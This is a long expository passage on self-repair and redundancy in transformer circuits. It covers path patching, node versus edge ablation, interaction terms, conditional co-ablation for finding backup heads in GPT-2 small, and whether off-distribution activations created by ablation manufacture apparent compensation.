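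The labels depend on whether an edge is included in each circuit, not on how large its effects are under noising and denoising. Chen and colleagues found that the three name movers feed the output through an ADDER. In the data from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, head 9.9 ranks high enough in both directions to count as part of an ADDER, even though its effect is almost nine times as large under denoising as under noising. The two studies used different corrupted prompts, and one tested edges while the other tested heads, so their results are not directly comparable. But the labels would not show such a difference in any study.

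The labels also change with the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many ADDER edges are labelled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges. Even then, ACDC produced roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while a method based on learned masks produced mostly ADDER edges. So the number of OR edges is not yet a measure of how redundant a network is.

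The arbitrary choice between redundant edges can also make one mechanism look like several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models on a simple copying task, with separate searches for common and rare tokens. These searches found different edges, but edges found with only one group of tokens also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most of the groups achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search was sampling from a set of interchangeable circuits, so finding two circuits in a model is not enough to show that it contains two mechanisms.

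## Path patching and removing several parts at once

In path patching, a researcher changes a component's output only along chosen connections. Ordinary activation patching changes that output for every later component that reads it, including any backup. Path patching can remove a head's direct contribution to the answer while its backup still receives the original signal.

### Two routes from one component to the output

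In the earlier toy network with a partial backup, component A outputs a = 1, component B outputs b = 0.8(1 − a), and the network outputs y = a + b. A affects y by two paths, one direct and one through B.

We can treat the paths separately by giving each one its own copy of A's output. If copy a₁ goes to the network's output y and copy a₂ goes to B, then y = a₁ + 0.8(1 − a₂). *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) does this for any network by copying shared parts until every path has its own input.

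| Path set to 0 | a₁ | a₂ | b | y | Fall in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A to output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A to B | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The second row gives the direct effect, because B still receives 1 and doesn't respond. The third row isolates the compensation, because only B's input has changed. The last row is an ordinary ablation and gives the total effect.

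Path patching will rank component A near the top, while ablation will rank it near the bottom, so a researcher who uses ablation may call it redundant. Both rankings are correct, because path patching measured A's direct effect and ablation measured its total effect.

The two path effects add up to the total effect only because the output is a simple sum. If the output were capped at 1, setting the path from A to B to 0 would not change the output, so the path effects would be 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −0.8. The total effect would still be 0.2.

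### Path patching in a real model

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their study of the name task. To measure how one head (the sender) affects a later part of the network (the receiver), they:

1. ran the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, and saved all the activations;
2. ran it on the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the altered one and every other head frozen at its original output;
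3. saved the receiver's input from that run;
4. ran the original sentence once more with only the receiver's input replaced by the saved one, and measured the logit difference.

The receiver can be another head's query, key or value. If the receiver is the end of the residual stream, path patching measures the sender's direct effect on the logits.

In the second step, Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers and normalisation respond, so their "direct" effect includes what the head does through later MLPs. If an MLP layer stops opposing a removed head, this measure already includes that compensation. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) defines the direct effect more narrowly, swapping a component's output after the last MLP has run and just before the final normalisation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*,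 treated MLP layers as separate steps on a path. To test the link between attention layer 10 and MLP 10, they patched the path that continues from MLP 10 to the logits together with the path that also passes through MLP 11. Direct effects from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

Path patching can also reveal redundant paths between the same components. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. They kept the original input on the paths named in the account and used a different text on all other paths into the induction heads. The account explained 28 percent of these heads' effect on the model's loss. They then added to the account the paths on which a first-layer head attends to its own position and passes on the token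 there, and the figure rose to 49 percent. The induction heads were apparently reading the same token both directly and through first-layer heads.

### Cutting heads or cutting connections

The same distinction affects how researchers test a circuit. In node ablation, they replace the outputs of all components outside the circuit. In edge ablation, they replace all connections outside the circuit, including those between two heads in the circuit. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by node ablation. During the test, the previous-token heads could still send information directly to the name movers, although the circuit has no such connection.

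*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) also tested the circuit with edge ablation. On average, the circuit then produced close to 150 percent of the full model's logit difference, much more than under node ablation. This makes it less faithful, because a perfectly faithful circuit would score 100 percent. The excess suggests that the connections missing from the circuit, on balance, reduced the model's preference for the right answer. Scores varied widely between prompts, with few near 100 percent and some above 10,000 percent.

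The results also depended on the replacement value. Another circuit, which identifies an athlete's sport in Pythia 2.8B, worked when the researchers replaced the other connections with averages, but its accuracy fell to zero when they used activations from another prompt. This looks like spoofing, since another athlete's activations can point to a specific wrong sport. Miller and colleagues conclude that asking which circuit is best for a task makes no sense without specifying how to isolate it.

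Later studies have found the same sensitivity in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing code documentation that work when the other connections carry activations from a corrupted prompt. When those connections carried average activations instead, two of these circuits scored 0.00, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The sensitivity seemed to increase with the share of connections cut, which is a problem for small circuits because testing them means cutting almost all the other connections.

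One response is to compare circuits only under the same ablation method. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every random set did worse. This shows that the circuits are better than chance under one ablation method, but not that they would be under another.

Whether two tasks appear to share a mechanism can also depend on whether we compare their heads or their connections. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in Gemma-3-12B and found that they overlapped much more in their heads and MLP layers than in their connections. The model seems to reuse the same components for several tasks but route information between them in partly different ways.

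### Why removing every head does less damage than removing 26

Removing more heads can do less damage, which suggests that damage doesn't simply add up. On the name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with the same heads' outputs on a sentence with random names, and the logit difference fell by 3.68. When they replaced only the 26 heads of the circuit, it fell by 4.75. The smaller removal did more damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual sentences can't explain the result.

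The explanation is an interaction between the circuit and the other 118 heads:

- Removing the circuit alone lowers the logit difference by 4.75.
- Removing the other heads alone lowers it by 1.44.
- Removing both lowers it by 3.68, which is 2.52 less than the sum of the separate effects, allowing for rounding.

That shortfall of 2.52 is the group interaction, which is negative. Removing the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone, which means they were then pushing the model towards the wrong name. This is possibly because they are still processing a sentence in which "John" occurs twice, without the S-inhibition heads to steer attention away from that name.

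This result also affects how researchers score a circuit's completeness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) treats a circuit as complete if ablating it leaves the same performance as ablating the whole model. A perfect score is 0, and a score of 1 means that ablating the circuit did nothing. The 26 heads would score (3.68 − 4.75)/3.68, or about −0.29, because ablating them lowers performance more than ablating the whole model does.

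### Interactions between heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising any set of components together is the sum of their separate noising effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets, so the heads' separate effects can't reliably predict their joint effect.

Two components have only one interaction term, which is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The term is 1 for an OR gate, where only removing both does damage, and −1 for an AND gate, where removing either one does as much damage as removing both. These signs are reversed for the interaction between one component and the rest of the network.

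In the name circuit, the interaction was negative for all 36 pairs made up of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that detects the repeated name. This makes sense for heads that work in sequence, because removing the earlier head matters less if the S-inhibition head that uses its information is already gone.

The backup heads were less consistent. Of the four that resemble name movers, three had almost the same effect whether or not Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers. Removing head 10.2, which copies both names, lowered the score by 0.05 in the intact network and by 0.31 once the name movers were gone. Head 11.2 worked against the right answer in the intact network and in favor of it afterwards. So the heads that most resemble name movers mostly don't compensate for the loss of the name movers, at least when the replacements come from sentences with random names.

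Two parts can have a positive interaction without being redundant. Each S-inhibition head has a positive interaction with each negative name mover, although the two kinds of head do quite different jobs. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 cuts the harm done by the negative heads by about half, and the formula counts this reduction in harm the same way it counts an increase in a backup's help.

### Parts that matter only together

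Joint removal can still expose overlap that single removals miss. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also studied the task in which GPT-2 small completes a year with a later one. Replacing the output of MLP 1 with its average over altered prompts lowered the score by 0.374, and doing the same to MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops. The extra damage was similar, at 0.194, when they used outputs from individual altered prompts instead of averages.

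Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports a much larger gap in small transformers trained to sort lists of numbers. Each model had four layers, with four heads and an MLP per layer. Ye looked for components with large gradients (the training signal for changing their weights) but little effect when removed. Across ten training runs, removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them in a run at once lowered it by 43.8.

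The joint drop is 14 times the average single drop. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage predicted from individual removals, but the natural prediction for a group is the sum of its members' drops. In another test, Ye removed only the two most extreme components in each run, and accuracy fell by 25.4 points, about four times the 6.2 points predicted by doubling the average single drop. The result varied a lot between runs. In one, the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop only 14. In another, the single removals did no harm on average, but the joint removal reduced accuracy from 73 percent to zero.

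Ye concludes that these components form a redundant circuit, but the way accuracy was measured could also explain the result. A sorted list counted as correct only if every number was in the right place, so removing any one component could make the model slightly less confident without changing many answers, while removing several together could cause many errors. The components would then be redundant for accuracy but not for the logits, so measuring the logits as well would help distinguish the two explanations.

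Removing a complete circuit may instead do too little damage. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of small neuron circuits, 20 neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95 percent of the model's probability for the next word on 14 of 16 story prompts. Removing the same neurons cut that probability to a fifth or less on only 11 of the prompts. On some of the rest, other neurons could evidently support the same word.

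### Conditional co-ablation

Trying every combination of components is impossible even in a small model. Gong and colleagues propose a cheaper search for cases where a researcher already knows the main components. Their method, conditional co-ablation, first removes a chosen set S, such as the three name movers. It then ranks the remaining components by how much more their own removal matters once S is gone:

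score(u) = E(effect of removing u after S is gone) − E(effect of removing u with S present)

Here E is the size of a change in the logits. If a removal changes the logit of token i by vᵢ, and the intact model gives that token a probability of pᵢ, the size is the sum of pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)² over all tokens, where v̄ is the average change weighted by the same probabilities. More probable tokens count for more, and adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change. Gong and colleagues average this size over prompts. The method doesn't require the correct answers to the prompts.

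A component gets a positive score only if removing it matters more after S is gone. A component whose removal matters equally with and without S scores 0, and an unimportant component scores about 0 because removing it never matters.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact network can miss a backup completely. In their example, q is 1 while S is present and 0 once it has been removed. Two other components, b and n, both have an activation of 1. The output is

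y = q + (1 − q)b.

While q is 1, the second term is 0 and y is 1 whatever b is, so removing b or changing it slightly has no effect on y. The same is true of n, which doesn't appear in the equation. The two components therefore have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. When S is removed, q becomes 0 and y equals b. Removing b now lowers y from 1 to 0, while removing n still does nothing.

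The proof applies to scores built from those three measurements of a single component. It doesn't rule out identifying a backup from its weights, its attention pattern, or how its activity varies with other components' activity. Real backups may also be only partly dormant.

Gong and colleagues also show that the change in a component's effect after S is removed equals the sum of all the component's interactions with members of S. If S consists of three name movers, the sum includes three interactions with single name movers, three with pairs and one with all three. The method measures only the sum, so interactions with opposite signs can cancel out.

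### How well it finds the known backups

On the name task, removing the three name movers only lowered the average logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. The next table shows what happened when Gong and colleagues also removed the backups.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

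Removing either group alone reduces the logit difference only slightly, but removing both reduces it by about twice the sum of the separate reductions. About half the original logit difference still remains, so the model has other ways of favouring the right name besides these eleven heads.

The researchers tested whether the ranking placed the eight known backups above the other 133 candidates. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind. A random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

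| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting the intact effect | 0.758 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers in the intact network | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with normalisation frozen | 0.983 |
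| Conditional co-ablation after removing three other heads of matched effect | 0.40 |

In the often-quoted comparison between 0.941 and 0.665, the lower figure is the best result only among methods that estimate each head's importance to the answer. Ranking heads by whether their outputs grow and shrink together with those of the name movers does almost as well as conditional co-ablation, without removing anything. The backups' resemblance to the name movers is therefore already visible in the intact network, and it is mainly their causal importance that is hidden.

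A ranking with an AUC of 0.941 can also have mistakes near the top. Known backups made up only four of the eight highest-ranked heads and about six of the top 20.

The last row of the table reports a test of whether any sufficiently damaging removal would reveal the same heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing. To test for rescaling, they held the normalisation factors at their original values. The backups kept about 81 percent of their scores, while the average score of the other heads fell below zero, which made the backups easier to identify.

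All of these results use zero ablation, the method's default. The researchers repeated the main test with other replacements and got an AUC of 0.974 with means, 0.961 with resampled outputs and 0.963 with random values drawn to match each head's usual mean and spread. The choice of replacement made more difference to single ablation, whose AUC ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means.

The labels are not fully independent of the method, because Wang and colleagues also found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list, without removing anything, of five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact network. Three of the five were known backups. Conditional co-ablation recovered this list with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

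### How much of the compensation the backups provide

A high rank doesn't show that a head repairs anything, so Gong and colleagues tested for repair by removing the name movers and freezing the eight backups at their original outputs. This corresponds to the second row of the toy example, where A's contribution is gone but B can't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

The name movers had contributed 2.52 directly, but removing them caused a drop of only 0.28, so something else made up for the other 2.24. Freezing the backups removed about a quarter of that compensation. The direct contributions also suggest other sources of compensation. The backups' total contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while the total for the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. Those heads include the negative name movers, whose smaller negative contributions probably explain much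 of the rise.

Freezing alone can't separate backups from counterweights, because freezing either one lowers the model's score. A frozen counterweight keeps opposing a contribution that is no longer there. The eight heads with the highest gradient-based scores included no known backups, yet freezing them lowered the model's score by 1.36, more than freezing the backups did.

When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' outputs grew by about 4, 8, 11 and 15 percent. By the test of intermediate values, the backups responded in proportion to the loss rather than switching on at a threshold.

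Evidence from other circuits is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed four different kinds of head, using three prompt templates for each, and used freezing to measure how much repair each head carried. These measurements correlated positively with the method's ranking in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, they removed the main induction heads along with ten more heads chosen by the method. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads. But averaged over model families, removing heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact network did slightly more damage. Conditional co-ablation has so far shown a clear advantage only on the name task, the only task for which Gong and colleagues had documented backups to check against.

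## Whether unnatural activations manufacture compensation

Conditional co-ablation identifies a backup by what it does after researchers have overwritten another component. The overwriting may put the network into a state that never arises in ordinary use, and the backup's activity may then be a product of the experiment. Internal states that no ordinary input would produce are known as off-distribution activations. The worry about them can be set out as an argument:

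1. An ablation can put a network into an off-distribution state.
2. Later components compute some output for every possible state, including states that never arose in training.
3. In such a state, a later component may respond as it never does on an ordinary input, and the response may happen to favour the right answer.
4. Researchers count any later response that makes up for part of a removed component's direct effect as compensation.
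5. So an ablation may create some of the compensation that researchers measure.

The second premise is true of any network, and the fourth follows from the definition of compensation. The open questions are how often ablations produce such states and how often the responses help.

A toy network shows that unnatural activations can create compensation. Suppose a component outputs a, which is 4 on half of all ordinary inputs and 6 on the rest. A later unit computes b = max(0, 3 − a), and the network outputs y = a + b. On ordinary inputs, b is always 0. Setting a to zero raises b to 3, so on an input where a was 4, the output falls only from 4 to 3. The direct effect is 4 and the total effect is 1, which looks like 75 percent repair. If a researcher instead replaces a with its mean of 5, or with a resampled 4 or 6, b stays at 0 and there is no compensation.

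The unit was already in the network, and the ablation only created the conditions under which it acts. We can call compensation "revealed" if some ordinary input also produces the response, and "created" if none does. If some ordinary inputs made a equal 2, they would also make b equal 1, and the same unit would be a working backup.

### Means and resampled values can be unnatural too

Replacing a component's output with zero can create an unnatural activation, because the component may never output anything close to zero. Replacing it with the mean can be just as unnatural. Suppose a component outputs a pair of numbers (p, q), and ordinary inputs produce four points equally often: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), which the component never outputs. A later part of the network that computes b = max(0, 1 − |p| − |q|) gives 0 at all four points but 1 at their mean.

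Resampling inserts a value that the component does produce, but the rest of the network still carries information about the original input. Suppose two components a and c always agree, both 4 or both 6, and a later unit computes b = max(0, c − a). If a researcher changes a from 6 to 4 while c stays at 6, b rises from 0 to 2 and the output y = a + b remains 6. This compensation occurs only because the intervention made a and c differ, which never happens in normal operation. Li and Janson's notion of spoofing covers such conflicts.

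| Later unit | Ordinary states | b on ordinary inputs | b after zero ablation | b after mean ablation | b after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, 3 − a) | a is 4 or 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, 1 − \|p\| − \|q\|) | Four points on a circle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(0, c − a) | a and c are both 4 or both 6 | 0 | 4 or 6 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 2 |

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that unnatural combinations are hard to avoid when researchers replace some coordinates of a state and keep the others. In the simplest case, the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at the top gives a state √2 × r from the centre, about 41 percent further out than the disc's edge. Mixing is certain to stay within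 the natural range only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of values of the others. The only convex shape with this property is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

If we list the outputs of all the heads as coordinates of one long vector, replacing one head's output produces a mixture of this kind. Heads that process the same sentence are bound to be correlated, so their joint outputs are unlikely to fill a box. But the proof shows only that some mixtures are unnatural, not that most are. If natural states are spread evenly over the disc, about one random mixture in ten falls outside it.

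Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move the states of language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first method adds the average difference between two classes of states. The second passes a state through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds it from a few learned directions. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find directions that carry a given variable, then swaps the activations along them between inputs. They compared altered and natural states by earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural states.

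This supports the first premise for interventions in general. But none of the three methods replaces a whole component with zero, a mean or a resampled output, so the measurements don't show how unnatural the states in the self-repair experiments were.

### A unit that no natural input activates

Grant and colleagues call a divergence from natural activations harmless if it doesn't change how later layers respond, for example because the next weight matrix maps it to zero. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but influences behaviour after the intervention, or if it changes behaviour only in contexts that the researchers didn't test. They stress that the classification depends on the claim under test. For a claim about redundancy, the pernicious case is a divergence that activates a hidden pathway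 which supplies the answer that the ablation removed.

Their worked example is a network with four inputs and three hidden ReLU units, in which a positive total score means class A:

- Unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Each class has two natural states. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the patch adds this vector to the class-B states to turn them into class A.

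| State | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

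The patch works in both cases, but in case 1 it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the score would conclude that the patch had revealed how the network normally represents class A.

Grant and colleagues test this by moving the patched state to the nearest blend of the two natural class-A states. Unit 3 becomes inactive and the score drops to 0, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the change of class. However, the nearest blend is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class-A states, and the network gives this average a score of 0. The patched state in case 2 has the same nearest blend, so it would also fail the test, even though it reached class A through unit 1, as natural class-A inputs do. The test therefore can't distinguish the hidden pathway from the natural one. The average is also another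 example of a mean that the network treats differently from the states it summarises.

In an extended version of the network, the patched case-1 state is classified as A until another input exceeds 0.75, and then as a third class, C. Without the patch, that input does not produce class C at any value below 1. Compensation created by the patch might therefore look like genuine repair on one set of prompts and produce errors on another.

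### Whether unnatural states help or harm

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) gives a reason to think that unnatural activations rarely create compensation. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models). For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still worked when they fixed every unit outside it at its mean over the training data. Critics object that mean ablation can put a model into an unnatural state. Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the units outside it, and that even then an unnatural state should harm performance much more often than it helps.

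If they are right, ablations hide compensation more often than they create it. An unnatural activation that disrupts later layers increases the ablation's total effect, which makes the network look less able to repair itself.

The name task also supports this. The right name changes from sentence to sentence, so a unit that responds to every unnatural state in the same way, like b in the first toy example, couldn't favour the right name every time. Later components could favour it consistently only if they already had a way to pick it out, amplify a preference for it, or stop suppressing it. An unnatural state might trigger such a mechanism, but it could hardly supply one missing from the weights.

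But there are exceptions. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head that supported the correct token sometimes raised that token's logit. Researchers also tend to select for exceptions. Wang and colleagues chose their backup heads from those whose effects had changed after the knockout, and Gao and colleagues searched many possible circuits for small ones that worked. Such searches can pick out the few unnatural states that help.

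Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test, mean ablation, is less strict than causal scrubbing, which requires that a supposedly irrelevant unit can take any value it had in training without affecting the result. In early experiments, they found causal scrubbing much harder to satisfy. The resampled values may have inserted misleading information, or the means may have been unusually favourable to the circuits. Gao and colleagues also checked that removing a circuit ruins performance on its task. This shows that the model needs the circuit, but not that the circuit would work on its own with other replacement values.

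### Dormant pathways

In 2023 and 2024, researchers argued about whether searches in real models find hidden pathways. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change a component's activation along one direction and leave the rest unchanged. They start with a toy network that has input x, hidden units (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. Unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, h₂ is connected but dormant, since it is always 0, and only h₃ carries the signal.

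Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The inputs differ along this direction because h₁ differs, and the patch spreads the difference equally over both units, adding 2 to each. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have replaced the signal, but h₃ still has its old value, and the change in output came from h₂, which is 0 on every natural input.

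Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that determines which of the two name positions the name movers ignore. They searched an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream just after it. They took the patches from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch would make the model rank the wrong name above the right one.

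| Activation patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that name movers don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

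In the MLP layer, most of the effect of patching the direction depends on a part of it that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the layer's whole activation slightly helps the right answer. In the residual stream, patching the direction and patching the whole activation give similar results. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching the MLP direction activates a dormant pathway, so its apparent position signal is an interpretability illusion. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect.

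Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, it would class h₃, the unit that carries the signal, as an illusion. Part of the direction along h₃ is disconnected in the technical sense, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, a patch from 5 into 1 along h₃ moves the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the full change.

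Wu and colleagues also dispute what counts as natural. If we describe the toy network by the sum and difference of h₁ and h₂, it computes x − x + x, and the supposedly illusory direction carries one of the copies of x. On this view, the patch reveals a fact about the network's structure. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the labels in the toy network depend on the choice of axes, but argued that in a real transformer, the equivalent change of axes would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

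The two groups also interpret the numbers differently. Wu and colleagues regard flipping 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find anything, and they note that a 50 percent fall in logit difference can be trivial if the model was already almost undecided. But the model was far from undecided here. On a sentence with the average logit difference of 3.5, a fall of 46.7 percent would reduce the odds on the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger, because each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and so may have captured nothing general.

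Both groups found that the MLP layer carries little position information in normal use, and Wu and colleagues reproduced the contrast with the residual stream. The groups are closer than the exchange suggests, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

The test with the disconnected part does seem unreliable, but the result for the whole MLP layer doesn't depend on it. If the layer carried the position signal, swapping its whole activation should have had an effect. Alternatively, the layer could carry two opposite signals that cancel, as in x − x + x, and the patch changed only one of them. The direction would then be half of a balanced pair, not a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many MLP layers contain pairs that cancel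 perfectly.

The dispute concerns directions chosen by optimisation, so it provides little evidence about how often removing a whole head creates compensation. But it shows that even a correct-looking answer on held-out sentences, with new names and templates, does not rule out a hidden pathway.

### Recovery from corrupted text

Models can also recover from damage to their inputs, when nobody edits their activations. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers to continue uncorrupted arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then corrupted 10 to 90 percent of the numbers in new sequences. With 40 percent corrupted, the ten-layer model still gave the right continuation about half the time. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters also often answered questions correctly when words were missing, replaced or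 misspelled.

To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck restored clean activations at individual positions. In the first layer of the ten-layer model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring a clean position had the larger effect, and near the last layer almost all the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. Removing half or even all of the heads in a single layer left accuracy close to normal, on average across layers.

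These results count against the strong view that repair appears only when researchers overwrite activations, because the network computed every internal state in the corrupted runs from an input. But they are only weak evidence about whether ablation creates compensation. An arithmetic sequence contains far more numbers than a model needs to work out the rule, so the model can ignore the bad ones and use its usual components on the rest. The redundancy is then in the text, and no component has to take over from another. Corrupted sequences are also unusual inputs for models trained only on clean ones, and may produce unusual states. Garg and Beck call their problem "related but distinct" from repair after an internal ablation.

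One of their findings bears on whether unnatural states help. In the ten-layer model, the final states of successful runs had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to those of clean runs, compared with about 0.40 for failed runs. This fits Gao and colleagues' expectation that moving far from normal states usually does harm. But it is only a correlation, and a state can differ from its clean counterpart without being unnatural.

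### Telling created from revealed compensation

Researchers can measure how far an ablation moves a network from its natural states, though the result depends on the measure. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (which score other models' answers), uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the component's mean relative to its usual variation in each direction. The library flags any patched activation whose distance exceeds 2. It labels the divergence pernicious if the patch also changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference, and harmless otherwise.

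This check can pass unnatural activations and flag ordinary ones. The mean has a distance of 0 by definition, so mean ablation always passes, even if the activations form a circle and the mean lies in its empty centre. Typical distances also grow with the number of entries in the vector. If a 768-entry activation follows a normal distribution, ordinary values lie about 28 from the mean, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them. And if an ablation creates complete compensation, the output hardly changes, so the library would label the ablation harmless, even though this is the case that matters here.

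The distance to the nearest natural state avoids the problem with the mean. Researchers should measure it across all the compensating component's inputs, because two values that are each ordinary may be unnatural in combination. In small synthetic classifiers, Grant and colleagues found that distance from natural states explained 73 percent of the variation in how well learned interventions transferred to new classes. But a large distance may be harmless, and a small one may activate a silent unit. These measures therefore need the kind of validation used in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), which tests detectors on interventions already known to be pernicious or not.

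An easier check is to compare replacement values. If a head compensates only under zero ablation, like the first toy unit, the compensation is suspect. The known backup heads in GPT-2 small do well on this check. Gong and colleagues found them with every replacement they tried, and their other controls make it less likely that the heads are reacting to damage in general. But agreement across replacements can't rule out a clash between the replaced activation and the rest of the network, since the third toy unit responds to zeros, means and resampled values alike. Ahmad and colleagues treat the three ablations as different doses of one intervention, so we can ask which doses fall within the natural range.

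The most direct check, which needs no ablation, is to find ordinary inputs on which the component is already nearly inactive and see whether the supposed backup contributes more. For the first toy unit, no input brings a below 3, so compensation never occurs naturally. If such inputs do exist and the backup is active on them, the compensation seen under ablation also occurs in normal use.

Natural compensation is hard to test for because a component may have a small output when the input doesn't need its function, in which case its backup should have a small output too. In GPT-2 small, the outputs of the backup heads tend to grow and shrink together with those of the name movers. This doesn't rule out natural compensation, because both kinds of head depend on the same earlier signals about which name to copy, and a strong signal could increase both outputs even if the name movers partly suppress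 the backups. A fair test would compare sentences on which these signals are equally strong but the name movers naturally contribute different amounts.

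## Whether the compensation was there before the ablation

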